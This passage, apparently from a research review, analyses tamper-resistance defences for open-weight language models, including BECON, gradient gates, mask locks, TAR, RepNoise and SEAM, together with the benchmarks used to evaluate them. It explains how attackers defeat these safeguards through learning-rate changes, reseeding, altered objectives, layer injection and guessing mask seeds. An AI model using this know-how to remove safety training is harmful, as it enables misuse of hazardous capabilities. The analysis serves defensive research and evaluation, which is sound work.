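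The BECON method adds a plateau term to keep the gradients small. During the defender's training, it simulates the shortest possible attack, one small step down the gradient of the harmful task, and penalises the resulting fall in loss. That fall is roughly the length of the step times the length of the gradient.

BECON also needs to estimate curvature with little compute, because the full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. It splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes one gradient per group. The longest gradient gives a lower bound on the largest curvature in an approximate Hessian, and the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest non-zero curvature. The defender then lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest. This partly conflicts with the plateau term, which favours short gradients throughout. Another term trains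 the model to refuse harmful requests, so BECON changes the model's answers as well as its trainability.

In one test, a company fine-tunes the model for a customer who has mixed harmful examples into the data. After this fine-tuning, a model with only ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers in 23.94% of its responses to harmful prompts. Adding the curvature terms reduced this to 20.13%, adding the plateau term instead reduced it to 10.40%, and adding both reduced it to 3.72%. The condition number, on which the earlier theory was entirely based, had little effect by itself.

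Published weights proved much harder to protect. After a short attack at a low learning rate, 1.00% of responses from a model protected with BECON were harmful. Making twenty times as many passes over the data raised this to 52.50%, and raising only the learning rate brought it to about 55%. Two earlier defences ended at about the same level, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. The learning-rate result is more damaging to the defence, because an attacker can find a suitable rate with a handful of short runs.

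The plateau helps explain this weakness. Rosati and colleagues point out that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it lets the attacker use larger learning rates safely. The Adam optimiser reduces the obstacle further because it compensates for small gradients. BECON also makes the model somewhat worse for other users. It lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 76.30% to 71.74%, and the score after fine-tuning on school mathematics from 18.17% to 15.97%.

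### Barrier locks

Training computes gradients by working backwards from the output and multiplying the derivatives of each layer. A module with a derivative close to zero makes the gradient vanish for every layer before it, and one with a very large derivative makes the gradient explode. A barrier lock adds such a module and is designed to leave the model's answers unchanged.

Sakamoto and colleagues require a barrier to be inseparable from the rest of the model and to get its form from training, because an attacker can remove or reverse a hand-designed module. They expect both requirements to be difficult to meet. Training a module to imitate part of a network tends to produce a smooth function with unremarkable derivatives, and the better a barrier hides and blocks gradients, the harder it is to maintain the model's quality.

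Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose a barrier meant to block only harmful training examples. They call it a Unidirectional Safety Gate and place it after the last transformer layer, where the model represents each token of text as a row vector h. The gate's first part, a cubic layer, computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

Since hWhᵀ is a single number, the layer changes the length of h but not the line it lies on. Huang and colleagues choose W by collecting the vectors that harmful examples produce and finding the directions perpendicular to all of them, known as their common null space. W keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions, so hW is zero for the collected examples. The layer's derivative is also zero for them, because every term in it contains hW.

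The second part, an inverse adapter, restores the original vector. If the cubic layer outputs y = sh, then yWyᵀ = s³, and dividing y by the cube root of yWyᵀ gives back h. Suppose W ignores the first coordinate and keeps the second. For h = (3, 2), s is 4 and the cubic layer outputs (12, 8). Then yWyᵀ is 64, its cube root is 4, and dividing by 4 restores (3, 2). But for h = (3, 0), s is zero and the output is (0, 0), from which no adapter can recover h, so blocking the gradient exactly also destroys the model's answer.

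Huang and colleagues avoid this by using an approximate null space, in which s is small but not zero, but the algebra then does not block gradients. In one dimension with W = 1, the cubic layer turns h into h³ and the adapter takes the cube root. At h = 0.01, their derivatives are 0.0003 and about 3,333, which multiply to 1. In any number of dimensions, the two parts together return their input unchanged, so gradients also pass through unchanged, apart from rounding. In the experiments, a separate rule in the training code blocks gradients by setting them to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold.

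A file of weights cannot enforce that rule on people who write their own training code. They could also delete both parts of the gate without changing the model's answers. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming a setting they call partially protected open weights, in which the provider secures the gate, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations, and the attacker may not delete, bypass, replace or retrain it. They discuss merging in theory but do not claim to have a finished product. The gate makes fine-tuning almost no harder for an attacker who can alter everything in the published model.

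Huang and colleagues set the gate's threshold high enough to block every harmful example in a reference set that covered the attacker's training data. Blocked examples have a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning on them was almost guaranteed to have no effect. On the hardest data set, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 3.5% to 78% in an undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights, and left it at 3.5% in the defended one. The gate also held the rate steady in the other five combinations of model and data.

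On the hardest data set, the gate also blocked 31% of harmless training examples for the Llama model and 21% for a Qwen model, though it blocked none on the two easier sets. Huang and colleagues add that slight changes in the format of the data can defeat the null space. An exact null space exists for only tens of harmful examples, because the vectors from a larger set soon span every direction. Any harmful examples that get through can gradually distort the geometry that the gate relies on.

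### Mask locks

Wang and colleagues choose the secret mask described earlier in a short warm-up, repeatedly selecting the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. They fix the selection once successive versions overlap by at least 99% for five steps, then train only the selected weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values. The model still uses these weights in every computation, so Sakamoto and colleagues are wrong to object that they contribute nothing when it runs, but leaving them untrained could still waste capacity.

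Someone without the mask fine-tunes all the weights, including those that were frozen during pretraining. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the frozen weights disrupts what the trained ones have learned. They assume that the pretraining loss is fairly flat in the trained directions and curved in the frozen ones. Under this assumption, they claim that one small fine-tuning step with learning rate η raises the pretraining loss by at least a constant times η².

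The claim does not hold in general. The proof sketch omits a term proportional to η, which is larger than the η² term when η is small. The omitted term can lower the loss because the frozen weights have not been optimised. Suppose the loss is 0.005(u − 1)² + ½(v − 1)², where u is a trained weight and v is a frozen one. This loss is flat in u and curved in v, as the assumption requires. Pretraining has brought u to 1 and left v at 0. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves v to 0.1 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. A rise in pretraining loss would also be weak evidence of a lock, because a model can get worse at its old task while learning a new one.

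The experiments give the mask more support. Wang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-weight model with and without the mask, then tested them on GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks. The table shows the larger model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning all its weights without the mask.

| Task | Unlocked, before | Unlocked, after | Locked, before | Locked, after |
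|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (2 answers) | 50.69 | 83.14 | 50.80 | 76.03 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (2 answers) | 50.58 | 79.37 | 50.72 | 63.75 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (2 answers) | 36.84 | 86.51 | 38.66 | 78.20 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (3 answers) | 36.77 | 71.17 | 32.81 | 59.52 |

After fine-tuning, the locked model did worse than the unlocked one on every GLUE task, and neither a different learning rate nor more passes over the data closed the gap. A random mask of the same size hindered fine-tuning less. Users who had the real mask generally did at least as well as those without it. Fine-tuning still improved the locked model's sentiment score by 25 points, compared with 32 for the unlocked model. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much extra compute would make up the difference, so we can't calculate a locking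 factor from their results.

Sakamoto and colleagues consider the scores before fine-tuning the most serious problem. Both models scored about 50% on several tasks with two possible answers, no better than guessing. Even a mask that badly damaged the model could hardly have lowered those scores further, so they are not evidence that the lock preserved the model's abilities.

The training budget was also tiny, at 20,000 updates on 32 sequences of 256 tokens each. That is about 164 million tokens, or one for every seven weights in the larger model. With so little pretraining, the locked model may have fine-tuned badly partly because it had learned less to begin with. Comparing how well the two models predict ordinary text would help to separate this effect from a genuine lock.

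The mask may also be easier to find than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that an attacker who can observe gradients, but doesn't know the mask's size or how it affects the gradients, couldn't tell whether an individual weight was trained or frozen because the two groups' gradients overlap too much. However, their plot of the overlap omits gradients close to zero, which they say belong mostly to frozen weights. An adaptive attacker would know to look there, and Sakamoto and colleagues suggest also checking the sizes of the weights and their second derivatives.

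The frozen weights can also reveal the mask, because they keep their starting values. A random number generator produces these values from a single number called the seed. An attacker who learns or guesses the seed and knows the setup can regenerate them and see which weights have not changed. Wang and colleagues used 42, a very common choice, in their experiments. A defender who relied on a secret mask would have to keep the seed secret too.

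### Is a learned lock self-defeating?

Sakamoto and colleagues have a more general objection to penalty locks, which they call self-defeating. The defender must use optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation, while the attacker has access to the same gradients. For this to show that the lock must fail, three premises have to hold:

1. The defender can find the lock only by following gradients.
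2. The attacker can compute equally useful gradients.
3. If gradient descent can reach the locked weights, it can also leave them cheaply.

Sakamoto and colleagues do not state the third premise, but without it, leaving might take the attacker great effort. They test a separate claim, that gradient descent may never reach a good lock in the first place.

They tested a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They searched for new weights by minimising the change in the network's outputs minus λΩ, where Ω is a stand-in for training difficulty. They tried two versions of Ω, the squared distance from the original weights and the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. For each, they tried 29 values of λ and three learning rates, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a cap on the length of the gradient.

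No run made Ω large while keeping the outputs the same. Heavier penalties moved the outputs further from the original. Such solutions do exist, because rescaling the two layers makes Ω large and leaves the outputs unchanged, but gradient descent did not find them. Applying the curvature penalty to only the first layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, made no difference.

The chain of two weights suggests why. From w₁ = w₂ = 1, the total curvature w₁² + w₂² rises fastest when both weights grow together, which changes the output. Rescaling the weights to 1/a and a keeps the output at 1 and makes the total curvature a² + 1/a². This is smallest at a = 1, where its slope is zero, so the penalty gives no initial push towards rescaling. The distance penalty also has zero slope at the start, in every direction. If pretraining leaves a larger network roughly balanced, the search may face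 the same difficulty.

A test this small can show that one simple kind of search fails, but not that defenders cannot find locks. A defender could start from weights that are already rescaled, or restrict the search to changes that preserve the outputs. A large language model may also allow many more such changes than a two-layer network. In any case, the target solutions were rescalings, which an attacker can undo by rebalancing, so reaching them would not have given the defender a useful lock.

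The two penalties are also poor measures of difficulty. Reordering a network's hidden units can move the weights a long way without slowing training. A total curvature of 200 could mean 100 in each of two directions, which is easy for gradient descent, or 199.99 in one and 0.01 in the other, which is hard. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that neither penalty measures difficulty directly, but argue that the real objective is unlikely to be easier to optimise.

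Zheng and colleagues' results count against that inference, because their gradient steps found badly conditioned solutions, including on tasks built from MNIST. Their problem was easier, though, since they targeted one task and had to preserve performance on only one other, whereas Sakamoto and colleagues tried to preserve the network's outputs in full. How well gradient descent finds a lock therefore seems to depend heavily on what the defender tries to preserve.

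The premise about equal gradients holds up better. The attacker lacks the defender's private data but has data for the new task, and the curvature on the new-task data slows the attacker down. Private data can even leave the defender exposed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that BECON may protect less well when the attacker's examples differ from those the defender used.

The defender and the attacker start with different objectives. The defender follows the gradient of Ω, which may be large at weights where the gradient of the attacker's task is close to zero, so entering a plateau could be much faster than leaving it. But the attacker can switch objectives and lower Ω while holding the outputs fixed. Zheng and colleagues' method includes a term that lowers the condition number for the pretraining task, and an attacker could apply the same term to the harmful task.

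The argument is weakest on the remaining difference, which is compute budget. The definition of a weight lock does not limit the defender's compute. Suppose adapting the original model takes 10 GPU-hours, building the lock took 50,000, and the attacker can escape it with a tenth of that. The first adaptation then takes 5,010 GPU-hours, a locking factor of 501. The attacker can escape, as the argument predicts, but the lock still meets the definition for that adaptation. The compute needed to escape is therefore not settled by the attacker's access to the same gradients or by the size of the defender's budget alone. Escaping BECON took only a higher learning rate.

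## Safeguards trained against simulated attackers

BECON's designers simulated an attacker who takes a single training step. In tamper-resistant training, defenders simulate dozens of steps and keep adjusting the model until the simulated attack fails. Their goal is narrower than that of the full weight locks described so far, which would slow every kind of fine-tuning. A tamper-resistant safeguard should let a company fine-tune the model on its own documents and stop only the return of an unwanted behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or recalling hazardous knowledge.

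The narrower aim spares ordinary users but gives the defender two extra problems. The model has to stop showing the behaviour before release, so its answers change. The defender also has to represent the behaviour with a set of examples, and the attacker can choose different ones. The locking factor still applies if "performance" means how fully the unwanted behaviour comes back. The factor is a minimum over every strategy, while a simulation covers only the strategies the defender thought to include.

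### Training against a simulated attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) present in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with an ordinary safeguard, which for hazardous knowledge is unlearning, or training intended to remove what the model knows about a subject. They then strengthen it with two nested loops.

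The inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy to bring the unwanted knowledge back. The outer loop plays the defender. It measures how well the attack worked and changes the original weights so that the next attack works less well. In symbols, the defender solves

minimise λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the set of weights that the simulated attack produces from θ, and E averages over a set of simulated attackers. L_TR is high when the attack has succeeded. L_retain is high when the model predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal representations of that text drift from their earlier values. The two λs set the balance between these two losses.

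An example with a single weight, w, shows how the loops interact. Suppose the attacker wants w to reach 3, and each attack step halves the remaining distance. From w = 0, a two-step attack reaches 1.5 and then 2.25. Let L_TR be −½(w − 3)², which falls as w moves away from 3. Its slope at 2.25 is 0.75, so an outer step with a learning rate of 1 moves the released weight from 0 to −0.75. The next simulated two-step attack starts there and reaches 2.0625.

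The outer step moved the start of the attack by 0.75 but its end by only about 0.19, because the attack brings different starting points closer together. An exact gradient would account for this, but computing it requires the Hessian at every simulated step. Tamirisa and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation and treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement to the weights. The defender's gradient therefore reflects where the attack ends but ignores how its path would change if it started elsewhere.

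In this example the defence gives almost no protection, because doubling the distance adds only one step to the attack. TAR can do better only if a large network has starting points from which the attacker's progress stalls.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work on self-destructing models had used the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps. They switched to the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when the model treats every next token as equally likely. After enough outer steps, this version resisted all 64 steps of a simulated attack.

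Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that differed in data, learning rate, optimiser and other settings. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The last two columns show accuracy on general-knowledge questions before any attack.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General, no defence | General, TAR |
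|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR looked far stronger than the four competing safeguards in the same comparison, which ended between 61.3 and 66.0 on biosecurity. However, an average is a poor summary of security, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 33% and one restored it to 70%, the average would be 34.4%, slightly below the figure for TAR. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by between 7.5 and 12.6 points.

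### Noise and self-destruction

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is meant to leave the attacker nothing to work with. Domenic Rosati, the lead author of the 2026 paper on convergence rates, proposed it with other researchers in 2024. As the network reads a harmful question and answer, each layer produces a vector that represents the text so far. RepNoise trains the model to make these vectors look like random noise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, write the objective of this family of defences as

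L_align − βL_h + αR_purge

L_align keeps the model safe and useful. L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means the defender raises it. R_purge measures how far the vectors for harmful text are from noise, and α and β are weighting coefficients. If the vectors carry no information about the question, later layers have nothing to build an answer from, and the attacker's gradient gives no useful direction.

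The objective does not guarantee this, however. R_purge compares the whole collection of vectors with a random distribution, and a collection can look random while each vector still depends on its input, just as an encrypted file looks random but still holds its contents.

RepNoise's designers made a more limited claim than TAR's. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), they claimed that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The claim covered only fine-tuning, and in practice only a modest range of learning rates. The designers acknowledged that high learning rates could break the safeguard.

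Self-destructing models work on a different principle. The attacker may recover the harmful behaviour, but the model should lose its general abilities in the process and become useless. SEAM, one such method, does this by setting two gradients against each other. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its central term as

L_SD = cos(g_h, g_b)

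where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. The cosine is −1 when the two point in exactly opposite directions. A small step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the ordinary loss by the length of the step times the length of g_b.

The cosine controls the angle between the gradients but not their lengths. For a step of length 0.01, the ordinary loss rises by 0.02 if g_b has length 2, but by only 0.001 if g_b has length 0.1. A model that already handles ordinary text well tends to have a short g_b. The damage then has to build up over many steps, but the defender set the angle only at the weights where the attack begins.

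Two other methods, CTRAP and SDD, aim for the same result in different ways. Like TAR, CTRAP simulates an attack, but it trains the attacked model to answer ordinary inputs with a fixed error token. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Its designers expect that an attacker who trains away these answers will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

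### Small changes to the test

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR by repeating the original evaluations with small changes. They used only the kind of attack that each defence's designers claimed it could withstand, and worked from the weights those designers had released. For TAR, they used a second version of the weights by default, at the designers' request.

A rerun of the published RepNoise test used the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples with a different random seed in each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Without shuffling, the rerun reproduced the published result. The original figure was therefore accurate, but it described only one of the many runs an attacker could make. New random seeds were also enough to make TAR fail in a test nearly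 identical to its original one.

An attacker can easily repeat a failed run. If a defence survives 70% of runs, five runs give the attacker an 83% chance of at least one success, and the first success takes about 3.3 runs on average. The defence therefore has a locking factor of 3.3, even though it would pass most single tests.

Results also shifted when Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly altered the fine-tuning settings, or changed the template that wraps each test question. They found that supposedly unlearned information often remained in the model and was easy to recover. They still regard both methods as early progress and accept that such defences may make some attacks harder.

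The claims for TAR have narrowed. The 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, reported tests against 28 attackers with runs of up to 5,000 steps, and called tamper resistance a tractable problem. The 2025 version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, lists 26 attackers, gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable attack budget, and concludes that progress is possible.

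In 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared earlier defences, including RepNoise, which Rosati helped design. They concluded that none of these withstood standard fine-tuning once the learning rate varied. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the fine-tuning steps until the model either answered 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly or broke down. The table gives averages over three seeds, with learning rates as multiples of the lowest one tested. RMU is an ordinary unlearning method with no simulated attacker.

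| Safeguard | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (not reached) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (not reached) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (not reached) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

At the lowest rate, TAR held for the full 510 steps and accuracy rose only to 30.7%. Testing only at that rate would have made TAR look excellent, but at the other rates it lasted 66 to 126 steps. RepNoise did about as well as RMU at every rate, so on this task its noise added little to plain unlearning. The comparison is a little unfair to RepNoise, which was designed to preserve refusals, but Rosati and colleagues report that both TAR and RepNoise failed in a separate test on harmful requests.

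TAR did raise the number of steps an attacker needed. An attacker who knew the best learning rate would have needed 66 steps against TAR and 10 against the unprotected model, a ratio of 6.6. One who tried all five rates in turn would have used 844 steps instead of 173, a ratio of 4.9. Part of that gap arises because the unprotected model started much closer to 60%. Compared with RMU at its best rate, TAR's advantage falls to a factor of about 2.9. These ratios are all upper limits on the real locking factor, since the comparison varied only the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues add that curvature-aware optimisers undid the earlier defences very easily.

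### Fifteen defences and their shared assumption

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a common reason behind such failures. They surveyed 15 defences, ten of them published since 2025, and started from the attacker's goal, a model that is both harmful and capable. To meet it, the attacked weights must satisfy L_h ≤ τ_h and L_c ≤ τ_c, where L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks and each τ is a threshold. A defence can block either condition. Anchoring defences are designed to stop L_h from falling, while self-destruction lets it fall but drives L_c up.

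| Strategy | What the defence shapes | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Internal representations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, RepNoise |
| Anchoring | The harmful gradient at the released weights | Booster, Antibody, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Anchoring | Low-dimensional changes to the weights | LoX, AntiDote |
| Anchoring | The alignment objective itself | KT-IPA |
| Anchoring | A simulated attack of several steps | MLAC, TAR |
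| Self-destruction | General ability after an attack | CTRAP, SEAM, SDD |

They also sorted the defences into four groups by their mathematics. Some defences keep good behaviour stable when the weights or representations shift slightly. Others strip information from the representations of harmful text. A third group penalises the outcome of a simulated attack, and a fourth makes the model worse elsewhere as it improves on harmful text. TAR uses simulation to keep the attacked model from gaining harmful knowledge, while CTRAP uses it to make the attacked model useless.

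In all four patterns, the defender controls the loss only near the released weights or along the path of one simulated attack, and assumes that the attacker minimises only L_h. None of the 15 defences comes with a proof that an attacker cannot reach harmful and capable weights elsewhere. A flat region around the released weights can stall an attacker who follows the slope of L_h from that point, but it leaves the rest of the loss landscape unchanged.

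The assumption is understandable, because nobody can list every possible attacker and a simulation has to fix some of the attacker's choices. TAR's designers widened their tests when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. Still, a real attacker can read the paper before choosing an objective and a number of steps, both of which are fixed for each simulated attacker.

Zloczower and colleagues tested this diagnosis on six of the defences: Booster, CTRAP, VAA, Vaccine, SAM-unlearning and SDD. They used the same attack on each, training the protected model in a way that departed from the assumed objective, and it broke all six. Harmful scores rose by 0.20 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while general ability stayed nearly constant for five of the models and improved for the sixth. A second attack, which kept the assumed objective but moved beyond the protected neighbourhood, also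 broke SDD. This suggests that attackers can exploit other assumptions besides the objective.

Zloczower and colleagues write that one family of attacks also covers RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, but they classified these three without testing the attacks on them. For TAR and RepNoise, the learning-rate comparison is separate evidence of the same weakness, since a modest change to the attack got past them. The rise in harmful score is not a locking factor, because it does not measure the resources an attacker needs.

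Kuo and colleagues found that two safeguards, TAR and SEAM, also fail when the attacker does no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that robustness to fine-tuning alone is too narrow a standard for open weights.

### Two benchmarks for tamper resistance

Defences are hard to compare when each paper uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt at a common test. It cites Casper and colleagues' observation that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that they resist a few hundred at best.

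Hossain and colleagues test 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals to deliberate attacks. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tries 40 configurations. They then report the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its value before the attack. They measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and whether its answer is specific and convincing.

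The limit on how much ability a model can lose changes the results. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, it cut one model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model may score as very harmful but be too damaged to give anyone practical help.

Even with the limit in place, the worst attack raised all 21 models above 0.74. Five of them were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose unprotected version reached 0.88. TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst case by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Failure to follow the answer format explains 8 points of that drop, and wrong answers explain the rest. The loss had been much smaller on Tamirisa and colleagues' own general-knowledge questions, so how much the safeguard appears to weaken a model depends heavily on which abilities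 a tester checks.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three base models. With four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), the average score after deliberate attacks stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacks still restored most of the harmfulness.

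These defences might have failed because Hossain and colleagues used the default settings, or because the attacks were stronger than the designers had planned for. To check, they weakened one attack by shortening it and diluting its harmful data, then tuned two defences against it. Tuning helped against the weak attack. For example, it lowered the harmful score for Booster on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 under the default settings to 0.07. But after the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored 0.82 or higher. The defences can therefore help against limited or accidental misuse, but they offer little security against a determined attacker.

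Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, focus on what happens during an attack. A safeguard that holds for 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both have failed by step 500. They test each model every 100 steps over a 500-step attack and compute

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where safety is the error rate on WMDP biosecurity questions and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The area under this curve, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1, is the tamper resistance integral. Multiplying at each step matters. A model that is safe but useless for the first half of the attack, and useful but unsafe for the second, scores zero at every moment, although its separate averages for safety and capability are both one half.

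Of the 11 models tested, Phi-3-Mini, which has no added tamper defence, came first with 0.358. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal representations during training, scored 0.321, and an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR came last with 0.145, though the paper's text gives 0.161. Its average safety was high at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144.

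Guessing on four-option questions would produce an error rate of about 0.75, so a model with an error rate of 0.917 has probably stopped giving valid answers, which is consistent with the formatting failures in TamperBench. Each test used only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and the gap between 0.321 and 0.316 is too small to mean much.

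TamperTest's scoring is also debatable because a self-destructing model that worked perfectly would lose its capability as soon as the attack began, and so would get a very low score. Rosati and colleagues instead count a model's collapse as a success for the defender. Theirs is the better choice for security, because a ruined model is of little use to an attacker. But a low score could still indicate a real problem if the model also collapses under ordinary fine-tuning, which a tamper-resistant safeguard should permit.

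### What a sound test varies and reports

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the makers of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating covers only that kind of attacker, those tools and that length of time. The claim that a model "resists 500 steps of fine-tuning" omits most of these details. To make a comparable claim about a model, testers would have to state which parts of the attack they varied, how much computing power they used, and how much of the unwanted behaviour came back.

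Testers have to vary the random seed, training code, learning rate, optimiser, data and objective, because the attacker controls all of them. They also need to include attacks that don't involve training, and at least some of the attackers should be adaptive. Zloczower and colleagues argue that results against an attacker who keeps to the assumed objective are only a best-case estimate.

An evaluation should report the most successful attack as its main result, along with the number of attempts and the spread between seeds. In Zloczower and colleagues' results for VAA on Qwen3-8B, the harmful score rose by 0.239 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.285 over three seeds. The average alone would make the defence look fairly strong on that model, but the outcome varied widely between runs.

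Testers should search for attacks on the unprotected model as thoroughly as they do for the protected one. They should also compare against an ordinary safeguard, such as plain unlearning, to see what training against a simulated attacker added. If the models start from different levels, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score partly reflects that difference.

Evaluators should measure a model's ability at least twice, before and after the attack. The first measurement should compare the protected model with the original, because any loss of ability affects every user. The second shows whether the attacker has a useful model. Reporting only the change during the attack can hide damage done by the defence. Zloczower and colleagues found that the SAM-unlearning model's average accuracy on ordinary tests rose by 26 percentage points under attack, which suggests that the released model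 had been badly impaired and that the attacker's training repaired it.

A defender who tunes a safeguard against one attack has to test it against others. When Booster was tuned on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack, it seemed to resist that attack almost completely but remained vulnerable to a stronger one.

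## The general argument against simple locks

Attackers have got past the locks described so far with matrix algebra, new learning rates and changed training objectives. A single argument explains why such different methods keep working. It has four premises:

1. The released model still contains the capability that the lock protects.
2. The attacker can read and alter everything that computes it.
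3. The attacker can reach an equivalent model that trains normally, for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch.
4. The defender commits to a lock first, and the attacker chooses a method afterwards.

Suppose the attacker spends R GPU-hours to reach the equivalent model and then c GPU-hours to adapt it, as much as adapting the original would have taken. The locking factor can then be no higher than

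(R + c) / c = 1 + R / c

The other premises give reasons to expect a small R. The attacker only has to make an existing capability trainable, which usually takes less effort than teaching it. The published file contains the whole lock, so the attacker has access to every part of it. Since the attacker moves second, R is the effort required by the easiest route that anyone finds after release, including routes the defender never considered.

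A lock is therefore only as strong as the bypass that takes the least compute. This does not prove that every lock fails. Suppose pretraining takes a million GPU-hours, an adaptation takes 10, and an attacker can recover an ordinary model with 1% of the pretraining compute. Recovery then takes far less compute than retraining, but R is still 10,000 GPU-hours, so the lock could multiply the compute needed for the adaptation by a factor of up to 1,001.

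Locks made from weight symmetries fail because their R is close to zero, but someone has to show this separately for each design. Rosati and colleagues have shown it for a whole class that includes their own lock, SpecDef, which multiplies chosen singular values of a weight matrix to raise the curvature and adds a layer that cancels the change. They prove that an attacker can use layer injection to undo locks that enlarge singular values. Layer injection splits each locked layer into several whose product is the same, so that each has smaller singular values, and the model grows only in proportion to the number of pieces. The claim that learned locks are self-defeating would extend this result to locks found by optimisation, but it doesn't establish how much compute the attacker would need.

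The argument no longer applies if a defender can make one of its premises false. There are serious proposals for doing this to each premise, but all of them give up something that a weight lock was supposed to preserve.

### Suppressed and missing capabilities

A model can stop showing a capability without losing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated this with a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the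 same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

The bilingual model's outward behaviour was the best any unlearning method could achieve, but its weights still held the Korean. Zloczower and colleagues similarly argue that the 15 defences they surveyed obscure the path to harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

The fresh model suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a new model. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it picks up what the old model still does and little of what the old model conceals. To save compute, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old weights instead of a fresh model:

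θ_start = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the copy is completely random. The damaged copy is then trained on the old model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the old model's performance on the tasks worth keeping, or has trained on all the pretraining data once. A larger α slows relearning but requires more training to repair the copy.

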